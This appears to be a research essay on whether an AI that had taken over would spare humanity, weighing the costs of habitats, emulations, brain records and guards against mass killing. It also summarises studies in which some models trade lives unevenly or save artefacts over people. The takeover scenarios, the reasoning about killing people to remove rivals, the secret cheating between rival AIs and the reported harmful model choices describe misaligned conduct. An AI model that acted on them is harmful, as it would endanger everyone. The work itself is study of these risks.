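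If the two AIs divided the galaxies in proportion to their size, the one that paused for a month would get 48.6 per cent instead of half if they doubled in size every year, and a third if they doubled every month. It could lose much more. Sandberg argues that when two equally advanced groups race from the same place, the one with more resources can win everything by sending the same probes to the same destinations as its rival and using its extra energy to make them faster.

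In his model, a group makes a share *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes reach √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. If the group uses 27 per cent of its matter for probes, they reach 96.3 per cent of the speed of light. A rival with 6 per cent less matter would have to use 28.6 per cent to send the same probes, which would reach 95.8 per cent. Ignoring the expansion of space, the rival's probes would arrive at a galaxy a billion light years away about five million years after the first group's.

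The smaller group could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, although a larger group that knew the plan could do the same. It could also gather resources from nearby stars before the long journey. In one of Sandberg's examples, a weaker group does this and reaches a star 200 light years away in 214 years, while a stronger group that goes straight there takes 240. Sandberg considers going straight there a serious mistake, because the stronger group could have claimed the nearby stars first. Collisions with dust may also limit everyone to the same top speed, in which case extra energy would no longer decide the race.

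By reaching an agreement, the AIs would avoid nearly all of this loss. If both paused for the same month, their relative sizes would stay the same, and each would lose only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could have reached. They could also divide the resources in advance, so that neither gained a larger share by growing faster. If only one AI cared about people, it could compensate the other for waiting. A ten-billionth of its own equal share would be more than six times the other's loss.

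Each AI would be tempted to break the agreement, because if it doubled in size every month, it could become twice as large as its rival by secretly building for a month. Cheating would be easiest to detect at the start, when all the factories are in one solar system. Sandberg warns that nobody could enforce such rules across large distances. An agreement also protects people only if its terms include them. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that several AIs could divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

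### Whether scanning would be quicker

Greenblatt's guess of a trillionth for keeping people only as emulations corresponds to a delay of two days, but scanning everyone even within a month would take an enormous amount of power. At 16,000 microscope-years per brain and 500 W per microscope, the microscopes would draw 8 × 10¹⁷ W, more than four times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. They would have to become nearly 30,000 times more efficient for a month-long scan to draw as little power as housing everyone.

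Preserving people's brains and scanning them later would be much faster than building shelters. The AI would still have to reach everyone, but its factories could expand while the chemicals preserved the tissue. Even if it killed people first, it would need equipment ready almost everywhere, because brain tissue begins to break down soon after death. If preservation saved a month, a patient AI without rivals would gain 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies, while an AI in a race with monthly doubling would finish twice as large as if it had built shelters.

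## The cost of guarding free people compared with keeping records

The figures for housing people leave out the power an AI would need to watch them. A living person, unlike an inert record, can sabotage a power station, join an army or help build another AI. Nate Soares thinks this gives an AI a reason to kill people even if it has no use for their land or atoms.

### People who could build a rival

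In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if the people themselves could not. The AI could protect itself by making all its infrastructure robust enough to withstand any later superintelligence, or by watching people closely enough to stop every attempt to build one, even while they tried to fool the monitors. Soares expects killing everyone to be easier than either.

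An indifferent AI would kill people if guarding them took even slightly more effort than killing them. An AI that cared slightly about people would weigh the resources needed to guard them along with food, shelter and delay, so the amount of guarding required matters.

The AI might not have to watch everyone. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks how a society could survive a technology that let small groups cause mass destruction. He thinks restricting materials and equipment would work against some such technologies but not against those whose ingredients are already everywhere. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover the information. Building a leading AI now takes data centres that are hard to hide and huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few factories. An AI that controlled the factories and data centres could leave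 most people unwatched. But as software improved, a rival AI might be able to run on computers that people already owned, and the first AI would have to collect those too.

A small population would be even safer for an AI to keep, because 5,000 people in a habitat could not replace the thousands of specialised firms needed to make advanced chips. So Soares's argument also gives an AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction a reason to keep very few people.

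### One guard for each person

Carl Shulman replied to Soares that several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with the person's own metabolism, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards could also look after the habitat and its machinery, so the AI would need some of them anyway. Shulman expects them to be copies of AIs and robots the AI already uses everywhere else.

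One H100 chip for every living person gives a rough test of this. At 700 W each, the chips would need

8.3 × 10⁹ people × 700 W = 5.8 × 10¹² W,

or about 6 TW. That is seven times the energy in everyone's food, close to a third of the world's energy supply, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. The real figure would be higher, because according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The total is then about 12 TW, or 1.4 kW per person, which is more than three times all the electricity the world generates.

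On present hardware, a single guard uses 14 times as much power as the body it watches, so Shulman's comparison with metabolism fails. It would hold if chips became 200 times more efficient, which Ho and colleagues consider possible with silicon. Each guard would then need 7 W. His comparison with a trillionth already holds for an AI that has surrounded the Sun, because a trillionth of the Sun's output would run 33 H100s for every person.

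Nobody knows how many chips a superintelligent guard would need. If each guard needed a thousand H100s, guarding everyone would take 7 per cent of the sunlight that falls on Earth, or 30 trillionths (3 × 10⁻¹¹) of the Sun's output.

Most people would not need a guard's full attention. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

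The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, and Bostrom doesn't estimate when it will reach that price. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year, so $140 per person would pay for one chip for every 125 people. Renting one for every person would cost $145 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces.

Surveillance has become much cheaper in the past. Schneier (2014), in *The Changing Cost of Surveillance*, quotes a study estimating that following a suspect with a GPS device cost 28 times less than having officers do it. But a GPS device shows only where someone is. To catch a person who was writing software for a rival AI, a guard would have to understand the software.

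An AI with little computing power could start by guarding the people most likely to build a rival. Ten H100s for each of 100,000 researchers and engineers would need 1.4 GW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Other people could learn the same skills, but that would take years, and the AI could add guards in the meantime.

### The risk that remains

Christiano claims that an AI could keep humanity in check with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and that the chance of serious trouble would then fall to well below one in a billion. He doesn't say how he arrived at either number.

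For a patient AI, the remaining risk of rebellion could matter more than the power its guards used. If a successful rebellion would take everything the AI had, a one-in-a-billion chance of one would mean an expected loss of a billionth of its resources. That is more than sixty times what it would lose by delaying its expansion for a month. An AI willing to give up only a ten-billionth of its resources for people would have to be surer of its guards than Christiano's figure requires.

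As the AI spread, it would risk losing a smaller share of its resources. Once it held a million stars like the Sun, it would lose a millionth of its resources if a rebellion took the whole solar system, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that would be an expected loss of only 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources. People who built a superintelligence then would also start far behind, because the nearby stars would already be occupied. Christiano's claim is therefore much more plausible for an AI with settlements around other stars than for one whose computers are all on Earth.

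### Expensive at first, then cheap

Bostrom's surveillance system would cost $1.2 trillion a year for 8.3 billion people. That is over ten billion times the $100 that Christiano gives as a trillionth of humanity's resources, so an AI that had just taken over could not guard everyone for a trillionth of what it owned.

The table shows how the share of power that guards need would fall as the AI's industry grew. It assumes that chips never improve, and it includes the power that data centres use for cooling and other equipment.

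| The AI's energy supply | One H100 per person | A thousand H100s per person |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world supply, 19 TW | 61% | 610 times the supply |
| 1% of Earth's sunlight | 0.7% | 7 times the supply |
| All of Earth's sunlight | 0.007% | 7% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With one chip per person, the share would fall below 1 per cent after about six doublings of industry, which would take six years if industry doubled every year or six months if it doubled every month. The guards would also delay the AI less if it waited to set aside power for them. If industry doubled every year, setting aside 12 TW when the AI had 100 TW would put it about two months behind, compared with three and a half days if it waited until it had 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight.

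The supply of AIs that could act as guards is already growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works about as many hours as four employees, so there would be roughly 33 million to 170 million agents, or one for every 50 to 250 people. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or one for every four or five people.

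Those chips could then do nothing else, and slow construction of data centres could delay their use. But Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If the number of top-tier agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year after 2027, there would be one for every living person within about four years. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, reaching one agent per person would take four to six years.

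To stop people as well as watch them, an AI could use robots, which might be harder to get than chips. One robot for every hundred people would mean 83 million robots. At $30,000 each, they would cost $2.5 trillion, about 2 per cent of a year's world output. But the current supply of precision gears allows only about 500,000 robots a year, and at that rate making 83 million would take 166 years. Drones are simpler to make, and an AI could also use human police, as Bostrom's system does.

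Early on, an AI that relied on human police could not guard everyone, because it would have to keep many people on its side. It would also need people to run its power stations, mines and chip factories, so killing everyone would soon shut down its own computers. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies through a transitional period.

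The danger that Soares describes would be greatest a little later, when robots could do most of the work but people could still do serious harm. Greenblatt thinks an AI that had seized less than full power might improve its chances of keeping that power, perhaps significantly, by killing most people. With many rogue AIs, he adds, at least one is more likely to gain from causing mass deaths, for example by releasing a pandemic. If industry grew fast, this period might last only months, but people would have to survive it before guards that use few resources could help them.

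### When people would fight back

The number of guards an AI needs depends on what else it is doing to people. Levin argues that people would resist the destruction of their environment. If so, an AI that planned to ruin Earth and save people in shelters would have to move them when they had most reason to fight. If only 1 per cent resisted, the AI would face 83 million people, more than serve in all the world's armed forces.

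An AI that left Earth intact would give people much less cause to rebel than one that moved them into shelters. It would lose more sunlight and time but could use fewer guards. Greenblatt's ranking, in which shelters use fewer resources than an intact Earth, doesn't include the extra guarding that shelters would require. That extra guarding would take few resources for an AI that already controlled every weapon and factory, because it could guard 83 million rebels as easily as it built the shelters, but for a weaker AI it could take more resources than the shelters themselves.

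The AI might also avoid a fight by persuading people to cooperate. If people trusted it as they trust Consensus-1 in "AI 2027", most might move willingly into comfortable shelters before the AI damaged anything. Resistance would be most likely if people found out about the plan before the shelters were ready.

Killing people could also start a war. An AI that tried to exterminate humanity and failed would face billions of people with nothing to lose, who might destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed. Soares's claim that killing people would be easier than watching them is right only if the AI could kill almost everyone quickly. A superintelligence might manage that with an engineered disease, but a weak AI would be taking a large risk.

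### Between freedom and storage

An AI could leave people free on Earth but take away their advanced computers. It would not need a guard for each person, because chip factories and large data centres are easy to spot, and a few satellites and inspectors could look for new ones. People needed nearly two centuries to get from James Watt's steam engine to the microchip. They would be faster a second time, because they would still have the textbooks, but the AI would have years to notice them rebuilding.

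The AI could not take away much more than computers without killing people. About half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, so a return to farming without industry would starve billions. Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to leave humanity alive but confined to the solar system and permanently held at a low level of technology. Shulman finds it more plausible that an AI would leave humanity a small share of resources, and thinks it would give up little by not imposing either restriction. If people kept their computers, though, the AI would have to inspect what the computers were doing.

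People could do less harm in a supervised habitat. The machines that supplied their air and food would also control what they could build, and nobody would have a chip factory. With microbial food and present energy use, a guard running on an H100 would raise the electricity needed for each person by 40 per cent. Sabotage would endanger the residents more than the AI, because the residents would all depend on the same air. They might persuade or deceive a guard, but a copy of the AI would be no easier to fool than the AI itself.

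Running an emulation on H100s would use so much power that guarding one with no access to the physical world would add no more than 0.02 per cent. The AI could pause the emulation, examine its memory or restore it to an earlier state. It could also withhold the computing power needed to build an AI inside the simulation.

A clever emulation might still escape by finding a mistake like the exposed control interface that o1 used in its security test. Unlike an escaped person, it could then copy itself, but each copy would need at least a petabyte of fast memory, so it could not hide on an ordinary computer. It would be more dangerous if it could write a much smaller program and send that out.

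| Arrangement | Main power cost per person | Added power for guards | Main remaining danger to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free on Earth without advanced computers | 21 MW of sunlight | very little | a hidden project to rebuild computers |
| Supervised habitat | 3.5 kW of electricity | 1.4 kW | sabotage or a deceived guard |
| Emulation without outside access | 7 to 28 MW on H100s | 1.4 kW | escape through a software flaw |
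| Inert record | almost none | about 0.2 W | theft or copying |

Of the ways to keep people alive, leaving them on Earth gives them the most freedom and requires the fewest guards, but it uses the most sunlight. An AI short of chips and robots but not yet short of sunlight might therefore prefer to leave them there. Once it had plenty of chips and wanted the land, moving them to habitats would suit it better.

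### Theft and copying of records

The figure of 0.2 W for guarding a record is based on a thousand stores, each guarded by a thousand H100s. Together the H100s would draw 1.4 GW, or 0.17 W per recorded person, which is about 8,000 times less than a separate guard for each living person would draw. An AI would probably protect these stores with the same defences as its other data, so guarding the records would add even less to its power use.

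A record cannot escape, but someone could steal it, especially if it were stored as compactly as DNA allows. A thief could also copy a record and leave the original in place, so the owner might never notice. Sending one petabyte at 100 billion bits a second would take about 22 hours. A fixed but unscanned brain is safer in this respect, because a thief would have to take the brain itself.

The AI would have reasons to care about theft of its records. If it hoped to sell them to aliens, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, a rival with a copy could undercut its price. A rival might also use stolen records to emulate the researchers who built the first AI and learn how they did it. For a time, such records could preserve the danger that Soares expects the AI to remove by killing people. But a rival that could run emulations would already have enormous computing power and might have little to learn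 from the researchers.

A theft could harm the recorded people far more than it harmed the AI. Greenblatt considers it unlikely but possible that someone would harm powerless humans to threaten another party, and he thinks the result could be worse than death. A thief with a record could make that threat to anyone who cared about the person. It could also run as many copies as it had computers for, whereas a living captive is only one person and eventually dies.

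Encryption would protect records against most thieves. The AI could encrypt each record with a secret 256-bit key, which takes up only 32 bytes, and store the key elsewhere. Encrypting a petabyte on a present-day processor would take roughly 10 million joules, about as much energy as a human body uses in a day. But losing the key would make the record permanently unreadable, so the AI would need to keep and guard spare keys in several places.

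Encryption would also have to last as long as the record. A thief could keep an encrypted copy for thousands of years and wait for a way to break the encryption. The AI could re-encrypt its own copies with a better method, but this wouldn't protect the copy the thief already had.

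## Whether a small cost would be paid

An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could house and guard everyone alive with well under a billionth of the Sun's output. Whether it would do so depends on what else it wants, because an AI can care about people a little and still never choose to use any resources on them.

### Slight preference and slight concern

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrated this with a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If both fruits cost the same, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending a hundredth of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over people whenever it couldn't have both.

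The commenter also doubted that a slight preference would last through a long plan, because the AI could change its mind at each step. If an AI made a hundred independent choices, with a 90% chance of sparing people each time, the chance that it would spare them every time would be only about 1 in 38,000. An AI that decided once and built machines to carry out the decision would avoid this problem.

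Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant something stronger than a slight preference. He meant that the AI would actually accept small losses in the decisions it faces, up to somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people, who merely happened to be using some of the matter first. But he points out that human motives aren't like that, since even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

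The commenter thought this described humans and committees better than AIs trained by trial and reward. If each committee member controls part of the budget, a member with a billionth of it can spend that share on people whatever the others prefer. But a mind with a single ranking of outcomes spends nothing on people unless it ranks doing so above the next best use of the money.

Greenblatt's definition makes his argument valid, but most of the uncertainty is then about whether an AI would have this kind of concern. He guesses that the chance of an AI being kind enough without any reward is roughly 50 per cent or a little higher. His overall figure of 85 per cent also counts trade with distant parties who would reward the AI for sparing people. Without trade, and with his 20 per cent allowance for failure, slight concern would protect people from industrial expansion in about 40 per cent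 of takeovers instead of 68 per cent.

### Absolute and fractional cost

Even a billionth could be a large amount. An AI might be able to reach 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range, and a billionth of those is ten trillion, or about 1,200 for each person alive.

In another online discussion, one participant argued that this absolute amount of resources is what counts, because an AI that filled a galaxy would understand matter better than a younger AI and could do more with the resources people used. The other replied that extra matter would rarely change such an AI's fate, since its fate can't change a hundred billion times as it explores a hundred billion stars.

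A commenter under Greenblatt's notes estimated how much computing an AI would give up to keep one person comfortable. The person might need 8 tonnes of matter. Made into an extremely advanced computer, that matter could do as much in one second as all today's computers could in about three billion years. Any other 8 tonnes would make an equally good computer, so the AI would still be giving up the same tiny share of all the computing it could ever do. The question is again whether it cares about the share or the amount.

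### Three kinds of preference

Suppose an AI owns one star and would give up at most a thousandth of it to keep people alive. It then gets the chance to expand to 10²² stars, but if it spares people it would lose a billionth of those stars, or 10¹³, mostly because of delay.

If the AI's satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources, every star is worth the same to it. It would still give up only a thousandth of a star for people, which is 10¹⁶ times too little. At this scale, about 57,000 stars become unreachable every second, so the AI would wait less than 20 billionths of a second for people.

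An AI with diminishing returns values each extra star less than the one before. A common way to write this is

value = ln(number of stars),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. Giving up a small fraction of its stars then costs this AI the same value whether it has one star or 10²². It would therefore still give up a thousandth of everything, which is now 10¹⁹ stars, a million times more than sparing people requires.

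A single want without diminishing returns could undo this. Suppose the AI also has one want whose satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of stars it has, and that with one star this want is only a trillionth as strong as the rest. With 10²² stars, the AI would lose 10,000 times as much satisfaction from giving up a billionth of them as it would gain from saving people. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that only one of an AI's hundred wants has to be unlimited.

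The third kind of AI values stars in proportion to their number but also counts a fixed penalty for every person it kills. If the penalty is worth one star per death, killing everyone alive counts as a loss of 8.3 billion stars. The AI would wait about 40 hours to avoid that loss, but it wouldn't give up 10¹³ stars. It would give up that many only if each death counted for more than about 1,200 stars.

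| Preference | Most it would give up for people | Spares people at a cost of a billionth (10¹³ stars)? |
|---|---|---|
| Value in proportion to stars | 0.001 stars | no |
| Diminishing returns | 10¹⁹ stars | yes |
| Diminishing returns, plus one weak proportional want | 10⁹ stars | no |
| Penalty of one star per death | 8 × 10⁹ stars | no |
| Penalty of 10,000 stars per death | 8 × 10¹³ stars | yes |

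All five AIs would leave Earth its sunlight if that were all they had to give up, because in the best case it is less than half a billionth of one star's output. They differ in whether they would accept a delay. The loss from delay grows with the number of stars an AI hopes to reach, so an AI that values stars in proportion to their number becomes less willing to wait as it hopes to reach more of them.

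Keeping 5,000 people would satisfy an AI that wanted humanity to continue, but an AI with a penalty for killing would still incur it for the other 8.3 billion deaths. But it could prevent births and let everyone die of old age without incurring the penalty. It also might not count letting people starve, or taking their brains apart to scan them, as killing.

### Living people or a record

An AI that values people enough to pay for their survival might still prefer to store them. It keeps living people instead of records only if

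value of living people − value of records > cost of living people − cost of records.

The living people must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they use, or it would do better to keep nobody. Living people carry the information that a record would hold, and the AI could scan them later. The left side is therefore the value the AI places on their being alive, beyond the value of the record.

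Suppose that keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and storing the information in their brains takes a trillionth. Suppose also that the AI would give up a millionth of its resources for that information, and another ten-billionth for the people to go on living. It then values living people at about a thousand times the resources they use. It would still kill them and keep the records, because this saves almost a billionth of its resources and loses only a ten-billionth in value.

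Reducing the resources needed to store records can therefore make an AI less likely to keep people alive. For example, an AI might value living people at 2 billionths of its resources and records at 1.5 billionths, when keeping people alive takes 1 billionth. The two rows differ only in the resources needed to store a record.

| Cost of records | Net gain from living people | Net gain from records | The AI keeps |
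|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billionths | 1 billionth | 0.7 billionths | living people |
| 0.001 billionths | 1 billionth | 1.499 billionths | records |

This effect has a limit, because the AI can never save more than the resources needed to keep people alive. In the second row it already saves 99.9 per cent of those, so the case for storing records instead would hardly be stronger if storage took no resources at all. Reducing the resources or time needed to build habitats would help living people more than increasing the resources needed to store records could.

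A record would fully satisfy many of the reasons an AI might have for keeping people, such as studying human history or selling information about humanity. The participant who thought absolute cost was what mattered suggested that an AI could wipe people out and keep a few yottabytes (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes) of genomes and connectomes in case it needed them. Everyone's connectomes would take up about eight yottabytes. Nesov's plan for restarting humanity would need even less storage. An AI would have to keep people alive or run them as emulations only if it wanted something for the people themselves, such as that they go on living or get what they want.

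Bringing people back could also take more resources than keeping them alive. *epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and resurrecting it later. It adds that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI. The resource argument is more convincing for ecosystems than for people, because ecosystems include many species that nobody has described, while human habitats would take a smaller share of the AI's resources the longer it waited to resurrect them.

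### How likely the needed concern is

Soares argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He concedes that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that an AI would do it in that way.

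The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies imagines an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to end. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Or it might use less matter by digitising everyone and leaving them in a simulation, where the first people to master the system would rule permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They also expect an AI's other wants to distort its concern for people, much as conservationists might remove deadly mosquitoes from the nature they preserve.

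Soares applies the same reasoning to himself. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. By analogy, the strongest competing use for the billionth of an AI's resources that could go to people may be creating a version of people that the AI likes better.

Christiano replied that someone who wanted to help a weaker creature would normally notice if it hated the plan and try something else. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive but warp them. Another participant expected even real kindness to fade as an AI reflected on it, because the AI might see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones it could create.

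Christiano's main evidence comes from humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. He is confident that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures' preferences, and he finds it odd to be sure that AIs will be a million times less kind than humans. Evolution did not specifically select for kindness towards the powerless, and he thinks almost nothing in training would select against a tiny amount of it. The counterargument he finds most compelling is that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas training continues as an AI becomes clever. He thinks continued training would remove kindness only if being kind were a real handicap in training.

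He also argues that a mind with many separate wants has more chances to include a kind one. If an AI had a thousand independent wants, each with one chance in a thousand of being a concern for existing people, the chance that at least one was would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

If each want had only one chance in a million, the result would be 0.1 per cent. Messy preferences therefore help a great deal only if kindness is fairly common among possible wants, and we cannot tell whether it is from the single example of humanity.

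Nesov bases his case on how developers make present AIs. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he suggests that training on human text, or partly successful attempts to teach AIs good values, might leave AIs as concerned for humans as people would be for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took trivial resources and was completely safe. One reader objected that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and with species they drove to extinction. Nesov accepts that a low resource cost helps only up to a point. Both conditions also matter because, just after a takeover, keeping people alive would take more than trivial resources and would not be completely safe for the AI.

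### What current models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how language models value human life. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much the models valued each outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

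The values often closely followed a logarithm of the number of lives or other goods in each outcome. In the example above, diminishing returns on the AI's resources spare people, but here the diminishing returns are on lives, which can work against most people. On a plain logarithmic scale starting from one survivor, the first 5,000 people would supply 37 per cent of the value of keeping all 8.3 billion.

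The exchange rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, the model valued lives from different countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended, and they did so 48 to 100 per cent of the time. These results cast more doubt on the ranking of nationalities than on the idea that models value human life, since a model can value all lives equally and highly.

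Inconsistency is a more serious problem. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 per cent of the comparisons, or 59 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 per cent. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But an AI with such inconsistent preferences might have no fixed share of resources that it would give up for people, and its choice could depend on how the decision came up.

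*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests the question more closely by putting models in charge of invented businesses where the more profitable or efficient option would hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmless option 96 per cent of the time, GPT-5 about 88 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 per cent and GPT-4o 44 per cent. When the gain from the harmful option rose from 10 to 50 per cent, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 hardly changed their choices, as if they were following a rule. GPT-4o and Gemini chose the harmful option more often, as an AI that weighed harm to people against its goal would.

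Sonnet 4's caution may not be concern for people, because it also usually gave up its goal when only cheap furniture or other replaceable objects were at risk. The results also depended on the prompt. When Simhi and colleagues told the models to achieve their goal and that nothing else mattered, Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56 per cent to under 1 per cent, while Sonnet 4's fell only to 90 per cent. The smallest gain in these tests, 10 per cent, is a hundred million times the billionth in the debate about takeover, so a model that would hurt people for 10 per cent might still refuse to do so for a billionth.

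In other tests, models choose whom or what to save. The models in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) nearly always saved one human over several dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than human adults or children showed. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the choice between living people and records, since its models had to save either human lives or irreplaceable objects. Gemini consistently saved a stranger over an ancient artefact. DeepSeek sometimes saved a vault of artefacts and let the people die, on the grounds that the artefacts had more "long-term value".
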